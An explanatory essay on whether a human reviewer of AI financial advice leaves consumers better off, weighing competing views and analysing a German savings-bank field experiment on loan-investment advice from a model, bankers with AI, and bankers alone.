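# Does keeping a human in the loop of AI advice leave consumers better off? Evidence from field experiments

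## What it means to keep a human in the loop of AI advice

Keeping a human in the loop means that a person can review, change or approve the output of artificial intelligence (AI) before it takes effect. For example, a bank that uses AI to advise its customers can send them the AI's recommendation directly, or it can keep a human in the loop by first showing the recommendation to a banker, who decides what to tell the customer. Clinics have the same choice with diagnoses, and schools with tutoring software.

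Policymakers tend to favor keeping a human in the loop of AI advice, and European law requires some form of it for certain decisions. They usually hope the human will catch the machine's mistakes. But the customer still has to decide what to do with the advice, and may treat a banker's recommendation differently from a computer's. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, tested this with customers of a large German savings bank. Such a test is hard to interpret unless it is clear what the human does and what would count as the customer being better off.

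Some definitions of human oversight assume that the human helps. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, defines "effective" oversight as human involvement that has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. That is a reasonable target for designers, but it is no use for asking whether humans help, because a human who did not help would not qualify. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price deliberately leave success out of their definition. They count anyone involved in a particular decision made together with an algorithm, including a person who rubber-stamps whatever the screen shows. This definition suits the question better because it leaves open whether the human helps.

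### Four arrangements with one name

The phrase "human in the loop" is still too broad. *Humanwashing* (2026) complains that it treats many kinds of human involvement as if they differed only in degree. Most deployed systems have no literal loop, because a model that has finished training produces an output that goes one way, to the person it concerns. For advice, the phrase is used for at least four different arrangements.

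**The professional has the final say.** A banker looks at the AI's assessment and writes the recommendation herself. She may agree with the AI or override it by recommending something different. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare a human in this position to a gate, since no advice goes out without her. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, distinguish "endpoint action", where the machine does its part and hands over once, from "involved interaction", where the work passes back and forth between human and machine.

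A banker who forms her own view of a borrower before seeing the AI's score is doing a different job from one who forms a view only after seeing it, even if both have the final say. Baum and Laux point out that a human's value as an independent check often depends on this difference. Formal authority to make the final decision may also have little effect in practice. Police officers in Durham, in the north of England, had the final say on what happened to suspects whose risk of reoffending an algorithm had scored, but according to the EDPS they frequently followed the score.

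**The professional can only approve or block.** Here the reviewer cannot rewrite the AI's advice. The two taxonomies classify this case differently. For Baum and Laux, the classification depends on the default. If nothing goes out until the reviewer signs, she is a gate, however routine her signature. If the advice goes out unless she steps in, she is a switch, and they would say she is "on" the loop rather than in it. Chiodo and colleagues would put both reviewers under "trivial monitoring", because neither can shape the content. The default surely affects how much bad advice gets through. For the customer, though, the inability to rewrite stands out, because any advice that arrives is the AI's own, unaltered.

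**The consumer can call an adviser.** The AI gives advice by default, and a human joins if the consumer asks. Vanguard's *CONVERSION OVERVIEW*, which compares the American fund company's advice services, lists a one-off consultation with an adviser for up to $250 and an ongoing service that combines digital advice with human support. The industry calls such combinations hybrid advice. Vanguard (2026) reported $456 billion under management in its service with human advisers on 30 June 2026, against $31 billion in its digital-only service. These figures show that a good deal of money is already in an arrangement where the client, not the company, often decides how much the human contributes. They don't show that clients prefer human advisers, because the service with advisers requires a far larger minimum balance.

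**The human only delivers the advice.** A doctor may tell a patient about a diagnosis that an algorithm reached without her. Crootof and colleagues call this an "interface role" and treat it as an edge case in which the person may be in the loop or only appear to be. On the definition above, the doctor is outside the loop because she cannot change anything. The case still matters here because the patient may not be able to tell. The source label is what consumers learn about who or what produced their advice, and it can change how they respond even when the advice stays the same.

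All four arrangements put someone between the AI and the consumer, or within the consumer's reach. In other cases the consumer is the only human involved, as when a client of a digital-only service reads a recommendation and decides whether to follow it. Much writing on humans in the loop does not distinguish this case from the others. They are easy to confuse because whether a human is in the loop depends on how the task is defined. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a lift, where no human is in the loop if the task is moving the car to the requested floor, but every passenger is if the task includes choosing the floor. A bank could likewise say that its customers are the humans in the loop because they make the final investment decision, and advice from an AI alone would then pass as human oversight.

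Research papers also use "human in the loop" in the wide sense. Chiodo and colleagues illustrate their categories with a driver who accepts or ignores a suggested route. In an online experiment reported in *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2022), participants could adjust an algorithm's recommendations before decisions were final, and their adjustments made the decisions worse. This result is informative about people who supervise an algorithm for themselves, but it is not direct evidence about customers who receive advice that a trained banker has already reviewed.

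### Making the advice and using it

Advice has two stages, production and consumption. In production, the AI, perhaps with a professional, turns information about a loan, a patient or a pupil into a recommendation. In consumption, the person who receives the recommendation weighs it against their own initial judgement and acts. A human who helps produce the advice can change both the recommendation and how the consumer responds to it.

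Each stage can go wrong in a well-known way. Automation bias is a reviewer's tendency to accept an automated output without adequate checking. The EDPS cites an experiment, published in *Radiology* in 2023, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. Their accuracy dropped significantly when the suggestions were wrong, even among experienced readers. Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to follow an algorithm's advice even when it is at least as good as a human's. Researchers disagree about how common it is. When Sele and Chugunova offered participants a choice between equally accurate recommendations, 66% preferred the algorithm's to the human's, and the share rose by 7 percentage points when participants could adjust the recommendation. Where the aversion exists, putting a banker's name on the advice might overcome it.

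Most research on human oversight measures the accuracy of the advice produced, but more accurate advice does not necessarily leave consumers better off. A customer gains nothing from advice she ignores, however accurate it is, or from advice that repeats what she already thought. If a recommendation is right about eight loans out of ten, and she would have been right about the same eight and wrong about the same two, following it changes nothing. Some mistakes also cost more than others. Lending to someone who defaults can lose most of the money, whereas passing over a sound loan forgoes only the interest, so two advisers who are right equally often can be worth very different amounts.

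### Counting the gain

The following notation separates these effects. Let a be adherence, the share of cases in which the consumer's final decision matches the advice. Let V be the value of the advice, meaning the average gain or loss to a consumer from following it instead of their own first judgement. Let c be the cost of the service per consumer. The subscript A marks advice from the AI alone, and H marks advice with a human involved.

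If consumers who do not follow the advice simply keep to their first judgement, then AI-only advice leaves the average consumer better off by a_A × V_A − c_A, and advice with a human by a_H × V_H − c_H. Subtracting one from the other and rearranging gives the gain from adding the human:

Gain = (a_H − a_A) × V_A + a_H × (V_H − V_A) − (c_H − c_A)

The first term is the effect of persuasion, which is the extra share of people who follow the advice because a human is involved, multiplied by the value of the AI's advice. The second term is the human's effect on the value of the advice, and it includes a_H because a change in that value matters only to people who follow the advice. The last term is the extra cost.

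Vanguard's prices illustrate the cost term. The company charges about $15 a year for every $10,000 in its digital service and about $30 in its service with human advisers, so the human would have to be worth an extra $15 a year per $10,000 to the client. That $15 is the client's price, not the company's cost, and it pays for other services besides reviewed recommendations. A bank might also absorb the banker's wage, in which case the customer would pay the same with or without the banker, though someone would still be paying the wage.

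Suppose that half of customers follow the AI's advice (a_A = 0.50) and that 65% follow it when a banker has the final say (a_H = 0.65). Following the AI's advice is worth 10 euros on average, and following the banker's is worth 9 because she makes the advice slightly worse. Persuasion adds 0.15 × 10 = 1.50 euros per customer, and the weaker advice takes away 0.65 × 1 = 0.65 euros. Before costs, the average customer is 0.85 euros better off with the banker, even though a study of accuracy alone might well have found that she did harm. At these adherence rates, customers would be better off with the banker as long as following her advice was worth more than about 7.70 euros.

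Persuasion hurts customers when the advice is bad. If the banker still raises adherence from 50% to 65%, but following the advice costs 10 euros on average with or without her, the middle term is zero and persuasion contributes 0.15 × (−10) = −1.50 euros. The average customer loses an extra 1.50 euros because the banker made a poor recommendation easier to accept. Higher adherence therefore helps customers only if V is positive, which can't be determined by counting how many people took the advice.

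The persuasion term is accurate only if the customers whom the banker wins over gain as much from the advice as those who would have followed the AI anyway, and they may not. Suppose two groups of 100 customers receive identical advice, one from the AI and the other under a banker's name. In the AI group, 50 people follow it and gain 10 euros each, for a total of 500 euros. In the banker's group, the same sort of 50 people follow it, and so do 15 more. If those 15 also gained 10 euros each, the banker would add 1.50 euros per customer. But perhaps they had held back because they knew something about their own finances that the advice left out, and they gain only 2 euros each. The total is then 530 euros, and the banker adds only 0.30 euros per customer. If they lose 5 euros each, the total falls to 425 euros, and the banker has done harm even though the advice is good for most people who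 take it. The 15 could also gain more than 10 euros each, if the customers most reluctant to listen to an algorithm are the ones whose own judgement is worst.

The identity still holds in all of these cases because V_H is an average over everyone who follows the advice, so it changes when different people follow. In the example with the 2-euro gains, V_H drops from 10 euros to about 8.15 although the advice is the same. A fall in V_H can therefore mean that the banker made the advice worse, or only that she persuaded people who had less to gain from it.

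Randomisation, which lets chance decide who receives which kind of advice, solves part of this problem. It makes the groups alike on average in everything else, including how good their first judgements were. Any difference in average outcomes beyond what chance would produce is then the effect of the advice. But customers still decide for themselves whether to follow the advice, so the 65 followers in one group may differ in other ways from the 50 in the other. It is therefore safer to compare everyone who was offered the banker's advice with everyone who was offered the AI's, whether or not they followed it.

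## Four views on whether the human helps the consumer

People who argue about keeping a human in the loop tend to hold one of four views. A banker who reviews AI advice might protect customers from the machine's mistakes, or she might make good advice worse by changing it. She might help mainly by getting customers to follow sound advice. Or she might lead them to trust advice that nobody has properly checked. More than one of these can be true of the same banker.

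### The human protects the consumer

One view is that consumers are better off with a human in the loop. EU legislators hold this view, and want people to be able to oversee high-risk AI systems in order to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The simplest argument for it is that a model learns from past data, which won't include everything that matters about a case. If a borrower's employer announced this morning that it was closing, a banker who had read the news would have a reason to doubt the loan, but the credit model wouldn't have that information. Yang and colleagues list similar weaknesses when they explain why policymakers want humans involved: AI copes badly with rare changes in its inputs and with shifts in the process that generates the data. On this view, a banker who can recognise such cases and has the authority to override the AI will stop some bad advice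 from reaching customers.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, Buckley, Zetzsche and colleagues (2021) focus instead on responsibility. They argue that AI has no values of its own and does not reflect on its conduct as we hope people do. Financial rules deliberately use vague words such as "fair" and "reasonable", which are hard for software to apply because their meaning depends on context. The more data an AI has about a person, the greater the risk that it will nudge her into buying something unsuitable. Regulators are badly placed to prevent this because the vendors who build these systems often understand them far better than regulators or the banks that buy them. Punishing the software would also be pointless, because fines and public shaming have no effect on it.

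Buckley and colleagues conclude that the law should hold particular people responsible for what a firm's AI does, so that nobody can use the excuse that it was a black box. Those people would have to investigate a system before the firm adopted it, and be able to explain its functions, limits and risks afterwards. Personal liability would give them a reason to do both properly.

The "human in the loop" in this argument is mainly a senior manager, who would not normally see individual recommendations. A bank could satisfy Buckley and colleagues by putting a named executive in charge of its AI and then sending customers the AI's advice directly. An experiment that adds a banker to each recommendation therefore tests the argument about information much better than the argument about responsibility.

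Buckley and colleagues also see ways their proposal could fail. Managers may not want to rein in an AI that makes a lot of money. Before the 2008 financial crisis, senior managers struggled to understand the risks of structured products and had little incentive to stop a profitable business. Personal liability should make managers more careful, but too much might drive good ones away from AI.

### The human makes good advice worse

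Suppose an AI is right about 80 loans out of 100 and a banker overrides it on 10 of them. If she chooses the 10 at random, she will on average correct 2 mistakes and spoil 8 good recommendations, leaving the advice right about 74 loans. To break even, the AI must be wrong about 5 of the 10 loans she overrides, even though it is wrong about only one loan in five. This gets harder as the AI improves. If it is right about 95 loans, she has to catch all 5 of its mistakes to break even on 10 overrides.

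This arithmetic treats all mistakes as equally costly. A banker who stepped in only to prevent ruinous losses could be wrong most of the time and still be worth having. But the arithmetic does show that, for the argument about information to hold, the banker must both know some things that the model doesn't and be able to tell when they matter.

*Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, argues that reviewers usually can't tell when the AI is right and when it is wrong. They step in anyway, which can make the result worse. Reviewers who are responsible for the final decision want to contribute something, and simply approving the AI's recommendations feels wrong to them even when it would give the best results. They also underestimate the AI, even after seeing figures on its accuracy, and may reject advice from a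 machine that they would have accepted from a colleague.

Another version of the argument is about consistency. Yang and colleagues trace it to work published in 2016 by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors on noise, which is unwanted variation between judgements that ought to be the same. Two bankers may give different advice about one loan, and one banker may judge it differently on Monday and on Friday, whereas a fixed scoring model always gives the same answer for the same inputs. These differences don't cancel out for individual customers, because someone talked into a bad loan gets no benefit from another banker being too cautious with a different customer. If bankers are free to adjust the AI's advice, customers lose unless the adjustments reflect real differences between the loans.

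Economists who study discretion note that a professional may override a recommendation because she has better information, but also out of habit, self-interest or overconfidence. A rule that lets her override it for the first reason also lets her do so for the other reasons.

The In-Mind article calls removing people impractical, undesirable and often ethically unacceptable, even though this argument, taken to its conclusion, would have banks send the AI's advice to customers unchanged. The article adds that removing people would limit performance to what the AI can do alone. It recommends that the AI indicate how confident it is and that, in some systems, only the doubtful cases go to a person. This position is much weaker than "humans make AI worse", and someone who thinks that humans protect consumers could accept most of it.

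### The human gets good advice followed

Both of those arguments are about how accurate the advice is. But many people are too nervous to act on good financial advice on their own. If someone they trust can calm them, they will follow it and benefit, even if that person doesn't improve the advice.

*Money Doctors* (Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, 2015) offers a theory of why investors pay advisers and fund managers who, after fees, do worse on average than the market. In this theory, clients are buying peace of mind as well as returns. They trust advisers whose advice is "costly, generic, and occasionally self-serving", just as patients trust their own doctor even when she gives the same routine advice as any other doctor would.

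In their model, an investor divides her savings between a safe asset and a risky one. The risky asset returns R more than the safe one on average, with variance v, and an adviser charges a fee f on whatever she puts into it. The investor dislikes risk in proportion to her anxiety, a, which is lower the more she trusts the adviser. If she puts a share x of her savings into the risky asset, her gain from doing so, with a deduction for the risk, is

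x × (R − f) − (a / 2) × x² × v

and this is largest when x = (R − f) / (a × v). Gennaioli and colleagues assume that an investor with no adviser is infinitely anxious, so she takes no risk at all and leaves her money in the bank.

Suppose R is 5% a year and v is 0.04 (a standard deviation of 20%). A woman with 10,000 euros has an adviser she trusts (a = 2.5) who charges 1%. She puts 40% of her savings, or 4,000 euros, into the risky asset. On average, it earns her 200 euros a year more than the bank would. The adviser takes 40 of that, which leaves her 40 euros worse off than the market but 160 better off than she would have been on her own.

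Suppose she instead has a cheaper adviser whom she trusts less. The fee is only 0.2%, but a is 10, so she invests 1,200 euros and expects to gain about 58 euros a year. After the deduction for risk, the expensive adviser is worth about 80 euros a year to her and the cheap one about 29. *Money Doctors* discusses human managers, not AI. But if customers trust software less than they trust a banker, the same reasoning implies that a bank could leave them worse off by replacing the banker with equally skilled and much cheaper software.

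Yang and colleagues apply a similar idea to AI advice, using the elaboration likelihood model, a psychological theory that people can be persuaded by two routes. On the central route, people examine the content of a message. A customer might reason that a banker and an AI will catch each other's mistakes, and follow their advice because she expects it to be better. On the peripheral route, people respond to cues that have little to do with content, such as whether they feel comfortable with the source. According to the theory, this route matters more when a decision is complex or unsettling, as investment decisions often are. A banker can offer reassurance and a sense of shared responsibility, which are hard to get from software.

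The effect could also go the other way. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that customers might think the banker only makes a good prediction worse, or might take her for a salesperson and become suspicious. They also say that if giving a human the final say overcomes algorithm aversion, it does so "for better or worse".

In the basic version of *Money Doctors*, trusting an adviser always leaves clients better off, because of two assumptions. Clients have accurate expectations about returns, and trust can reduce their anxiety about investing but not their ordinary dislike of risk. An adviser can therefore make an overly cautious client take more risk, but not more than she would accept without that anxiety. Gennaioli and colleagues then drop the first assumption and let clients be too optimistic about fashionable investments, as many were about internet shares in the late 1990s. Advisers now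 do best by pandering to that optimism, because clients who trust them will invest more, and pay higher fees, if they can buy what they already wanted. Trust then helps advisers sell overpriced investments.

### The human makes unchecked advice look checked

Ben Green (2021), a public policy scholar at the University of Michigan, thinks that human oversight often gives people a false sense of security. He is writing about policies that require officials to oversee the algorithms governments use. He argues first that people can't reliably do this job, partly for practical reasons. For example, he pointed out that the people who oversee automated decisions about Gmail accounts have tight schedules and many cases to get through (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

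Green thinks that requiring human oversight does harm when the oversight doesn't work, because the requirement still reassures people. Agencies adopt algorithms they might otherwise have rejected, since a human is supposed to catch the errors. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who approved the decision. And if a law restricts only fully automated decisions, an agency can escape it by adding someone who approves everything. The people affected may then be worse off than if nobody had promised them a human, because the promise replaced the question of whether the agency should use the algorithm at all.

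Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that their proposed oversight works before the public reviews and approves the plan. Agencies could still keep a human reviewer who has been shown to help.

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the nearest human, such as a reviewer, may take the blame despite having had little control over the failure. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her examples is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had misidentified the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. Yet press coverage soon turned to the safety driver, who faced possible criminal charges.

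Elish writes about blame, mostly in accidents, and does not claim that a human operator makes people trust a machine more in the first place. But her argument extends Green's in a way that matters for advice. If a banker's name makes a recommendation credible and a customer loses money on it, she may blame the banker, which would protect the AI's reputation. The bank may then retrain the banker and leave the AI alone, so other customers get the same bad advice.

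It is hard to say how often this would happen in banking. Elish expects crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents. She contrasts these with the case of the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Investigators had spent months on that case and traced the fault to the manufacturer before the press reported on it. Bad loans also come to light slowly, which might give people time to find the real cause. But a small loss, such as a saver losing 50 euros, would not prompt a public inquiry.

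Elish disagrees less than she appears to with Buckley and colleagues, who want a human to take responsibility. The senior manager they would hold responsible can investigate the AI, refuse to buy it or have it switched off, so she has some control over what she answers for. Elish objects to holding people responsible without that control. A bank that made its branch staff sign hundreds of AI recommendations a day would be doing what Elish warns against, not what Buckley and colleagues propose.

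### The same rise in adherence, for good advice or bad

*Money Doctors* and Green's critique of oversight lead to opposite opinions of the banker, but both give reason to expect more customers to follow AI advice when her name is on it. An experiment that finds this increase can't show which is right, because they disagree about whether the advice deserves it.

Why more customers follow the advice also matters. Suppose a bank gives both good and bad recommendations, and half of its customers follow each kind when the source label mentions only an AI. The bank then adds a banker's name. If 65% now follow the good recommendations and still only 50% follow the bad ones, the banker's involvement is helping customers tell them apart. If 65% follow both, her involvement is only making customers more likely to follow the advice, whether it is good or bad.

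In that second case customers can still gain. If a good recommendation is worth 10 euros to someone who follows it, a bad one costs 10 euros, and 80% are good, then the extra 15% who follow raise the average gain by 0.15 × (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10) = 0.90 euros per customer. If only 40% are good, they lower it by 0.30 euros. Customers who respond to the banker by the peripheral route, because she makes them feel comfortable, won't notice whether the advice is good or bad. Somebody else has to make sure the advice stays good, and the bank has less reason to do so if the banker's name persuades people either way.

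This is why one favourable experiment could support the case for reassurance without answering Green's concern. Green worries about what organisations do when nobody is testing, and researchers who run a trial with a bank will usually have built or tested the model with some care.

### Three cruxes

The disagreement depends on three questions that evidence could help to answer. One is whether the human raises the value of the advice. Researchers can test this by comparing how well the AI's and the banker's recommendations would have paid in the same cases. If the banker's overrides do better on average than the recommendations they replace, that counts against the argument that she adds noise, while if they do no better, that counts against the argument that she protects customers by knowing more. If the overrides make no difference, both sides have overstated their case, and the banker's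 value depends on how customers respond to her.

The next question is whether the human raises adherence, and why. If customers follow the advice no more often when a banker backs it, or follow it less because they suspect a sales pitch, the case for reassurance fails. So does the fear that her name gives the advice unearned credibility with customers, although Green could still be right about officials and regulators. If adherence rises, researchers need to find out whether it also rises for bad advice, and whether it still rises when customers know the reviewer had no time to check the advice or no power to change it. Customers who stopped trusting the advice in those cases would be much harder to mislead than Green's argument suggests. Evidence that reviewers in ordinary working conditions reliably stop bad advice would count against it more directly.

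The last question is whether consumers gain after costs. If customers who were offered the banker's advice ended up with more money after paying for it, removing her would be a mistake, even if she does add noise. If they followed her advice more often but ended up with no more money, or if her fee was larger than the gain, reassurance would not be a good reason to keep her. *Money Doctors* gives some reason for concern about fees, because in its model trusted advisers can charge more than their services cost, and competition doesn't bring fees down to cost. A trial in which the bank pays for the banker would not show whether customers still gain after paying such fees themselves.

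None of these results would do much to settle whether Buckley and colleagues are right about responsibility. A test would have to compare firms whose managers are personally liable for their AI with similar firms whose managers are not, over a period long enough for things to go wrong. If bad AI advice harmed customers of the liable managers' firms just as much as customers of the other firms, that would count against the proposal.

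## The savings-bank experiment: design and results

The experiment by Yang and colleagues, published in the first 2026 issue of *Management Science*, covers both how AI advice is produced and how customers use it. The team ran it in autumn 2021 at two branches of one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering a new product that would let customers invest in personal loans. A customer would put money into a stranger's loan, earn interest if the borrower repaid it, and lose the money if the borrower defaulted. Bankers and an AI first produced advice on a set of these loans. Customers then saw the advice and decided which loans to invest in.

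### The AI

The AI was a loan-default predictor typical of its time, not a language model. It used the loan's amount, term, interest rate, monthly instalment and purpose, and the borrower's income and occupation, to estimate the probability of default. Customers could not ask it questions. It had no data about them, and its advice was meant for the bank's typical customer.

The team trained this model, a neural network, on about 1.06 million past loans from LendingClub, a large peer-to-peer lending platform. For 73% of the loans held out of training, it correctly predicted whether the borrower would default. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how common defaults are. If borrowers repay 73% of loans, a model that predicts repayment for every loan will also be right 73% of the time.

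A second measure, the AUC (area under the curve), avoids this problem. It is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen loan that defaulted than to a randomly chosen loan that was repaid. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. This model scored 0.71, so it did better than guessing but still often ranked a pair wrongly. Yang and colleagues consider this ordinary for the field. They cite an earlier study whose models reached 69.8% accuracy with four facts about each loan and 78% with thirteen.

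The AI used the model's probabilities to give a risk rating and a recommendation on whether to invest. The rating followed the bank's seven-step scale, from "extremely low" (a chance of default under 10%) to "extremely high" (90% or more). The AI recommended investing whenever the expected payoff was higher than that of keeping the money. At 10% interest a year, 100 euros grows to about 133 euros in three years, and under the experiment's rules a default wiped out the whole sum. Investing in such a loan therefore pays on average only if the chance of default is below about 25%, which means the AI could advise against a loan that the borrower would probably repay.

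### How far the bankers moved

Twenty-seven experienced bankers from the two branches took part over two weeks in September 2021. The team had picked 24 loans that were not in the model's training data, balanced across risk levels and between defaults and repayments. Each banker assessed ten of them, drawn at random. The bankers first rated each loan's risk and recommended whether to invest, without any AI input. They then saw the AI's risk rating and gave their own rating and recommendation again, which made them gates in Baum and Laux's terms. The team withheld the AI's recommendation so that the bankers would have to think about the rating and could not copy the answer.

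The team drew one of each banker's first recommendations and one of her final ones, and paid her ten euros for each that turned out to be correct. A recommendation was correct if it was to invest in a loan that the borrower repaid, or not to invest in one that defaulted.

However, each banker had the same seven facts as the AI and could add only her experience, so the design gave her little chance to protect customers by using information the model lacked.

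Before the bankers saw the AI's rating, their own ratings differed from it by an average of 1.42 steps on the seven-step scale. Afterwards the gap shrank by 0.49 steps, or about a third. The share of loans on which their recommendations matched the AI's rose by 11.9 percentage points, from 58.5% to about 70%. The AI influenced the bankers without producing extreme automation bias, though hiding the recommendation will have helped to prevent that.

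### Did the advice stay as good?

The bankers' final recommendations were correct 3 percentage points less often than the AI's. The difference was not statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold (p = 0.23). If bankers made no difference on average, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in 23% of such experiments. Yang and colleagues conclude that giving the banker the final say "does not compromise the quality of the advice".

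The test can't establish that quality held up. A non-significant result means the data don't rule out a difference of zero, but they may not rule out a large difference either. Working back from the p-value, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 8 points worse than the AI to 2 points better. An 8-point loss would matter a good deal to people who invest on this advice. To show that quality held up, the team would have needed to state in advance the largest loss they could tolerate, for example 5 points, and then show that the interval excluded anything worse. With 27 bankers and ten loans each, the interval doesn't exclude losses larger than 5 points. The test also covers only these 24 loans, and another 24 might have suited the bankers better or worse.

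HEC Paris' *Adding a human touch makes the AI financial advice more persuasive* (2025), a press release from the business school where two of the researchers work, is firmer still. It quotes the lead author as saying that involving a banker "preserves the quality of advice". It would be fairer to say that the bankers may have made the advice slightly worse, and that the experiment was too small to tell.

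The bankers' final recommendations differed from the AI's in about 80 of 270 cases. Because there were only two possible recommendations, either the banker or the AI was right in each of these cases. The bankers' net loss of 3 percentage points amounts to about 8 recommendations, so they were right in roughly 36 of the 80 cases and the AI in 44. If the AI was wrong about 27% of the time, as in testing, bankers who disagreed with it at random would have been right in only about 22. So the bankers may well have had some ability to spot the AI's mistakes, but they needed to be right in 40 cases to break even. This is uncertain because the team chose the 24 loans to include a balance of defaults, and the AI may have made more mistakes on them than it did in testing.

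Comparing accuracy alone also slightly favors the bankers, because they were paid for being right, while the AI's rule was designed around the customer's payoff. For example, the AI would advise against a three-year loan at 10% interest with a 30% chance of default, since the interest doesn't make up for the risk. A banker paid for correct recommendations should recommend the same loan, because she will be right 70% of the time.

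The AI seems to have helped the bankers. In slides for a 2023 talk, Yang and colleagues compared the bankers' recommendations before and after they saw the AI's output, and concluded that a good AI could improve the accuracy of bankers' advice to customers. For a bank that now relies on bankers alone, that result may matter more than whether bankers improve on the AI.

### Advice from "a banker"

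The team then drew ten of the 24 loans at random and used the same ten for every customer. The bank insisted that all customers who received a banker's advice get the same advice, because it feared complaints if customers found out that others had been told something different. The team therefore used the bankers' most frequent final rating and recommendation for each loan. The team told customers that the advice came from one banker who had worked with an AI.

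Their reason was that a customer paired with a random banker would be most likely to hear the most frequent advice. This is true of any single loan, but across ten loans hardly any banker would agree with the majority every time, and the majority may well do better than an individual banker. With 270 assessments of 24 loans, about 11 bankers had looked at each one. If each of the 11 has a 70% chance of being right and they err independently, the majority is right about 92% of the time, because six or more of them rarely err on the same loan.

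The bankers' errors were not independent, because they all saw the same seven facts and the same AI rating. A loan that seemed sound and then defaulted would have fooled most of them. A majority vote can also be less accurate than a single banker. If each of the 11 has a 40% chance of being right about a misleading loan, the majority is right only about 25% of the time. Taking the majority amplifies whichever way the bankers lean and removes the variation between them.

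That variation is the noise that some critics of human involvement worry about. Customers in this experiment never encountered it, so the results show how people respond to bankers' typical advice, but not how they would fare with advice from whichever banker they happened to get.

The ten loans appear below with the advice customers saw. The figures in brackets are risk ratings from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high).

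| Loan | Borrower and purpose | Interest and term | AI's advice | Human-AI advice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Self-employed, business | 18.25%, 5 years | Don't invest (6) | Don't invest (5) | Repaid |
| 2 | Engineer, credit-card debt | 7.26%, 3 years | Invest (2) | Invest (2) | Repaid |
| 3 | Salesperson, car | 5.32%, 3 years | Invest (1) | Invest (1) | Repaid |
| 4 | Engineer, debt consolidation | 10.99%, 3 years | Invest (3) | Invest (4) | Repaid |
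| 5 | Care worker, credit-card debt | 9.99%, 3 years | Invest (3) | Invest (5) | Defaulted |
| 6 | Lorry driver, credit-card debt | 21.99%, 5 years | Don't invest (6) | Don't invest (6) | Defaulted |
| 7 | Self-employed, debt consolidation | 15.41%, 5 years | Don't invest (5) | Don't invest (5) | Defaulted |
| 8 | Care worker, renovations | 19.99%, 3 years | Invest (4) | Don't invest (5) | Repaid |
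| 9 | Engineer, renovations | 15.99%, 5 years | Don't invest (5) | Invest (4) | Repaid |
| 10 | Team leader, credit-card debt | 7.69%, 3 years | Invest (2) | Invest (5) | Repaid |

Both sets of recommendations were right about seven loans out of ten. They differed only on loans 8 and 9, where the bankers' majority corrected the AI's mistake on one loan and made a mistake of its own on the other. The ratings differed on six loans.

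Some of the Human-AI advice is odd. Loan 10 has a rating of 5, which on the bank's scale means a 60% to 80% chance of default, yet the advice is to invest at 7.69% interest. Loan 8 has the same rating and term and pays far more interest, but the advice is not to invest. The bankers may not have treated the ratings as probabilities. Or the most common rating and the most common recommendation for a loan may have come from different bankers, so the customer received a combination that few bankers, or perhaps none, had given.

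### What the customers did

Research assistants approached customers at the two branches between 4 October and 26 November 2021, and 137 took part. Their average age was about 45, and the oldest was 89. Each received ten euros for taking part. For each of the ten loans, they also received a separate stake of 100 euros to invest or keep, so they didn't risk their own savings.

Customers first rated the risk of all ten loans and made their decisions without advice, and they learned only afterwards that they would receive some. The computer then randomly assigned each customer to one of three arms. In the AI-only arm, customers received the AI's advice and knew it came from an AI. In the Human-AI arm, they received the bankers' majority advice and knew that a banker had worked with an AI and had the final say. The Human-only arm received the same advice as the Human-AI arm with no mention of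 the AI, which helps narrow down why people respond to a banker. Everyone then rated the loans and decided again. The advice appeared on a screen, so no customer met the banker presented as its source.

The team promised that at least one participant in ten would win a prize. For each winner, they drew one of her twenty decisions, ten made before the advice and ten after, and paid her what it had earned. Twenty people won, receiving 107.65 euros on average. Because the early decisions could also count, customers had a reason to take them seriously, so those decisions are a reasonable record of what people would have done unaided. The incentive was weak, though, because any one decision had less than a 1% chance of being paid out.

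The team excluded seven of the 137 participants for straight-lining, or giving the same answer for every loan, in the first round. This exclusion is less worrying than most because they gave those answers before seeing any advice. That left 130 people, with 45 in the AI-only arm, 42 in the Human-AI arm and 43 in the Human-only arm. The AI-only and Human-AI arms did not differ significantly in age, appetite for risk or initial decisions.

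### How much more often they followed it

Yang and colleagues count a customer as following the recommendation whether she agreed with it from the start or changed her mind to match it. The simplest comparison uses loans 2, 3, 6 and 7, where customers in both arms saw the same rating and recommendation. On these loans, 79.2% of decisions matched the advice in the Human-AI arm, where a banker was involved, and 68.3% did in the AI-only arm.

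Measured as a change from customers' first decisions, the banker's advantage is about 14 percentage points instead of 11. Before any advice, 65.5% of decisions in the Human-AI arm (110 of 168) and 68.9% in the AI-only arm (124 of 180) already agreed with what the advice would be. After the advice, the number in agreement rose to 133 in the Human-AI arm but fell by one, to 123, in the AI-only arm. Some customers in the AI-only arm may have moved towards the advice while others moved away, but on balance the AI's advice on these four loans had no effect.

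The main result comes from a regression that estimates how much more likely a final decision was to match the advice in the Human-AI arm than in the AI-only arm, holding other factors constant. It controls for the customer's age, her attitude to risk, how consistently she linked her risk ratings to her decisions, her initial decision about the loan, and how far that decision was from the advice. It also controls for the day of her visit, the particular loan, and the advice she received on it.

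The estimated effect was 15.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 4.6. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 25 points, so the effect is very unlikely to be due to chance, though it could be modest or large. The standard error accounts for the fact that the 869 decisions in the analysis came from only 87 people. Several decisions by one customer provide less information than the same number by different customers, and ignoring this could make the result look more certain than it is.

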